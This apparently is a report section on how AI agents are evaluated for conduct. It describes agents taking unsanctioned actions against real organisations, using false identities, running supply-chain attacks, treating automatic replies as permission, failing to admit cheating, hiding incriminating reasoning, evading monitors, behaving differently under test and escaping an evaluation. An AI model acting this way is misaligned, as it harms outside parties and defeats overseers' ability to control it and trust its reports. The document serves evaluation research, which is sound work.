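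An agent can answer both questions well by repeating what people have written about passwords. The third test more closely resembles what goes wrong in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without permission.

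### Stated and enacted conduct

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared promises with behaviour in the same runs. The researchers asked agents built on three models how firmly they would follow their rules, then put the agents under pressure to break those rules. The agents gave a strong or absolute commitment in every run, but broke it in 6.2 per cent of runs with GLM, 5.5 per cent with DeepSeek and 2.9 per cent with Gemma.

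Agents that broke a rule were just as likely to have promised compliance as agents that kept it, so an evaluator learns nothing from the promise. However, the question was very general. Asking about the specific situation might have distinguished the agents better, but the researchers didn't try it.

Models can also pass ordinary safety tests and then misbehave once they have more freedom. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, who put models from several developers in a fictional company where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. The researchers gave them harmless business goals, then made those goals conflict with the company's plans. The models misbehaved only when they had both autonomy and conflicting goals.

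Having a model reason about its values first doesn't reliably make it follow them. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) used 4,941 scenarios to compare the values that models stated, their reasoning and the dialogue they then wrote. The dialogue often departed from the stated values, even after explicit reasoning. The study tested written dialogue rather than actions, so it is weaker evidence about agents that can send emails or change files.

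If models had special knowledge of their own tendencies, a model's answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than another model's answers do. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found almost no such advantage. On its measure of how well answers predicted a model's behaviour, the model's own answers scored 0.24, while other models' answers about themselves scored 0.35. Each model's answers fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than they fitted other models' behaviour. The researchers concluded that models have a theory of how AI systems behave in general, but not of how they themselves behave.

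A general theory is least useful where models differ most. In the same study, differences between models made up about 4 per cent of the reliably measurable variance in capability, because largely the same subjects are hard for all of them. In tests of how agents apply policies, these differences made up about 97 per cent. The scores for self-description are still above zero, and the researchers cite other work in which stated preferences predicted behaviour in particular settings. A questionnaire may therefore help researchers choose which behaviours to test, but it can't replace the tests.

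Evaluators can also question a model after the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in AISI's cyber tests, models that had cheated often failed to admit it, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI has a simpler test of honesty. It sets a task that needs web search, disables the search tool and checks whether the model mentions the problem in its final message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra did.

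### Moral competence and imitation

Good answers to moral questions may come from recall. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, including researchers at Google DeepMind, distinguishes moral performance from moral competence. Performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. Performance in this sense covers acceptable output in any format, including answers to multiple-choice questions.

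The researchers want evidence of competence mainly to predict how a model will behave. Nobody can test a model on every decision it will face, and a model that gives the right answer for irrelevant reasons may go wrong when the case changes. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the researchers works, gives organ transplant allocation as an example of a decision that would require this evidence.

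Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- The facsimile problem: a model may reproduce patterns from its training text that look like moral reasoning.
- Multidimensionality: a good decision depends on many moral and non-moral considerations, and a case also contains details that should make no difference.
- Pluralism: people around the world hold different moral views, so a model that they all use can't be marked against one society's answers.

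Some researchers recommend combining adversarial and confirmatory evaluations. An evaluator might, for example, take a familiar case about who should receive a donated kidney and change one detail at a time. A patient's chance of survival should usually affect the decision, but the patient's surname should not. A model that had only learned the familiar case might change its decision when the surname changes, or fail to change it when the chance of survival does.

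*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) proposes cross-examination instead. Argumentation theory supplies a list of critical questions for each common type of argument, such as whether a cited expert is an expert on the point at issue. The evaluator asks the model these questions, on the theory that an imitation will fail when someone challenges its individual steps. But training text also contains people defending their arguments, so a model could imitate the defence too. Passing is better evidence if nobody has written about the case.

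Evidence of moral competence would not establish how a model will act. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that moral competence in a strong sense would include motivation and concern for others, which current models lack. Haas and colleagues use a less demanding definition. A model could weigh the right considerations when someone presents it with a case, yet fail to notice that it faces a moral choice during a long software task. Conversely, someone who only needs an agent to leave passwords alone can block its access to them, whatever the agent's reasons.

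### Unsanctioned actions in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes misconduct that nobody had set out to test for. In July, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, which had to break into a simulated network. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, and had given the models open internet access so they could download tools. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time.

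In 10 of the runs, AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, directed at real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

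The agents' instructions partly explain their behavior. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly. A test with unclear limits measures both whether an agent can work out what its instructions allow and whether it stays within those limits, and an evaluator can't easily separate the two afterwards.

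Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 per cent of its runs, but that rate is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. That agent also left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

The incident shows an advantage of open-ended tasks over questions. An evaluator can ask only about misconduct that somebody has thought of, and AISI had not expected agents to target real people. The agents turned to deception without being told to, while looking for a way to finish a hard task.

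### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation based on these events. An agent works on a difficult cyber challenge, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access seems to have been left on by accident. The agent actually has no network connection, and other language models write the responses to all its actions. The evaluator counts how often the agent attacks software suppliers outside the test.

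In September 2026, AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra, which it had again tested with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

Clearer instructions greatly reduced the number of attacks. OpenAI's system card, published earlier that month, reports that AISI found 60 attacks in 499 runs (12 per cent) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and 2 in 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12 and 29.2 per cent figures probably reflect different versions of the test or ways of counting, so the difference between them isn't good evidence that the model changed.

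In a group of runs that were especially likely to lead to violations, Astra always considered in its written reasoning what was in scope, but it often went ahead anyway. It also tried to ask for permission 81 per cent of the time. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Scoring agents only on whether they ask for permission would therefore have ranked Astra as the safest of the three.

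OpenAI's own tests, which it also ran without the usual safeguards, rank Astra and Sol in the opposite order from AISI's. Where OpenAI specifies the reasoning effort, its figures below are for the maximum setting.

| Behaviour | Tested by | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a decoy planted in the test's own equipment | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
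| Looks for a way around a warning at work | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | 0% |
| Completes an attack on an outside software supplier | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both sets of results may be correct. In the school studies, pupils who did well on one science task often did badly on another, and models' conduct also seems to vary between situations. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on decoys like those in its test, but did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. That training may have carried over to the decoys better than to the outside suppliers. It is therefore risky to call one model "safer" than another because of a single test. The 0 per cent result on decoys would have been a bad guide to the supplier attacks.

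### Evaluation awareness

In AISI's tests, Astra often reasoned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. A system's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the 29.2 per cent figure is much weaker evidence about what it would do on a real network.

A system asked whether it would use a colleague's password can infer from the question which answer the evaluator hopes for. Almost any question about conduct has this problem. An evaluator can hide the purpose of a task, but only if nothing in the files, the instructions or the behaviour of the tools reveals it.

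Evaluators usually measure a system's awareness of being tested by having a judge model read its written reasoning and count the runs in which the system mentions being in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that the share of such runs rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run. Apollo found higher rates in a near-final version of Astra, which mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the second-highest setting.

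The effect on a score resembles that of leaked questions. If a is the share of runs in which the system recognises the test, then

observed violation rate = a × rate when it recognises the test + (1 − a) × rate when it doesn't

Suppose a system recognises half of its test runs as tests and breaks no rules in those runs, but breaks a rule in 2 per cent of the others. The evaluator would measure a violation rate of 1 per cent. In real use, where the system seldom suspects a test, the rate would be close to 2 per cent. If the system recognised 95 per cent of the test runs, the evaluator would measure a rate of 0.1 per cent.

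Awareness of being tested can also raise the observed rate of unsafe actions, because a system may be careless if it thinks its environment is simulated. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their permitted bounds. An action that looks like an artefact of the test could therefore also happen outside a test.

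A model that rarely mentions being tested may rarely suspect a test, or may rarely write its suspicions down. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness of being tested and only three days of testing.

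### Whether realism helps

The obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's work with Codex. It kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, had the model being tested produce that turn, and used another model to simulate the tools. Monitors then rated any misconduct from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above, and Sol received 73. Those levels cover actions such as deleting cloud data without asking.

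References to being evaluated appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6 per cent of these tasks, far less than in Apollo's tests. This suggests that realism reduces such references, though the tasks and counting methods differed. The rate was 2.8 per cent for Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original work, which came from a mixture of models. So even a test made from real tasks seems to have aroused more suspicion than the original work did.

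OpenAI also measured realism by showing a judge model the real and simulated versions of a task and asking which was real. The judge chose Astra's simulated version 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if it couldn't tell them apart. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all tasks. The ranking of the two models on this kind of work therefore doesn't seem to depend on expressed awareness of being tested.

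Building a convincing environment from scratch is harder. In April 2026, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in an isolated test system. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred its operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Complete realism doesn't remove the uncertainty either. The internet was real in the July runs, and AISI still couldn't be sure when the agents understood that their actions had real effects.

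### What a clean record proves

Serious misconduct may be so rare that a test never catches it. If a system breaks a rule with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, then

chance of no violations in n runs = (1 − p)ⁿ

The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent. For large n it is approximately

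highest compatible rate = 3 ÷ n

A system that completes 300 runs without a violation could still have a true violation rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, it would break the rule about 10,000 times in a million uses. The table gives the upper limit on the violation rate for other numbers of runs without a violation.

| Runs without a violation | Highest compatible rate | Possible violations in a million uses |
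|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 55 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

The true rate may be far lower, or zero. But an evaluator would need three million clean runs to show with the same confidence that a system would break a rule no more than once in a million uses. The same calculation applies to questions. After three hundred good answers about passwords, an evaluator can conclude with that confidence that no more than 1 per cent of such answers would be bad, but can't put any limit on how often the system would misuse passwords.

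The limit holds only for conditions like those of the test. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra labelled data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would cause harm, the model falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the limit on the rate of falsification at 0.015 per cent. Under the ordinary prompt, which lacked that explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 per cent, more than ten times that limit.

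As in capability tests, repeating a scenario adds less evidence than running a new one. If the 300 clean runs are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the system always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the limit is about 10 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

Missed violations weaken the result further. If a monitor catches a share s of violations, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (n × s), so missing half of them doubles the limit. OpenAI's monitor flagged nothing in 54,218 simulated tasks at level 4, the level reserved for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor would catch only one such action in ten, the limit is 0.055 per cent, or 550 in a million uses. Nobody knows how often the monitor detects plans of this kind, and Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when researchers told it to.

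### Harm from the tests themselves

Performance tests carry a risk that questionnaires don't, because an agent being tested can attack real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The agents had been working on some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges that OpenAI later used to build its decoy test.

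Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during tests, because a misconfigured environment was connected to the internet. In AISI's July incident, by contrast, the institute had provided internet access on purpose, and its agents never left their isolated machines.

AISI has responded by restricting internet access in its cyber tests, monitoring runs as they happen and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that by December AISI was running the Zero Energy network with the internet off. Turning the internet off protects outsiders, but it also prevents evaluators from seeing whether an agent would misuse access. To find out, they have to simulate the internet, which gives the agent more clues that it is in a test,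 or allow limited access to the real one under close supervision.
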